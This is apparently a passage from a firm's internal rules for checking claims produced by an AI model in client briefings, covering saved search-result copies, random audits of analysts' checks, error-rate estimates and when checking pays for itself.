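| Revision | We review these rules on March 1, 2027, and sooner if the AI model changes or an error reaches a client. |

The rule on search results covers the mistake that the Crown Prosecution Service's prosecutor appears to have made. The saved copies matter because a manager who only repeats a look-up cannot detect an invented check if the claim is true. If she opens one copy in ten at random, and the analyst has attached an irrelevant page to five checks in every briefing, she has about an 88% chance of noticing within four briefings. The firm should discipline someone who invents a check but not someone who writes "unchecked", or people will stop writing it.

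The two random checks in each briefing take 20 minutes and let the team estimate how often the claims it would otherwise skip are wrong. If the team writes ten briefings a month, it will have 60 results after three months. If none of the 60 claims is wrong, the error rate is probably below 5%, which is not low enough to justify fewer checks. If three are wrong, the best estimate is 5%. At that rate, a $10 check that catches 90% of errors is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than about $222, so the team should lower its $500 threshold. If the provider replaces the model during those three months, the team should start a new count, because the earlier results apply to a tool it no longer uses.
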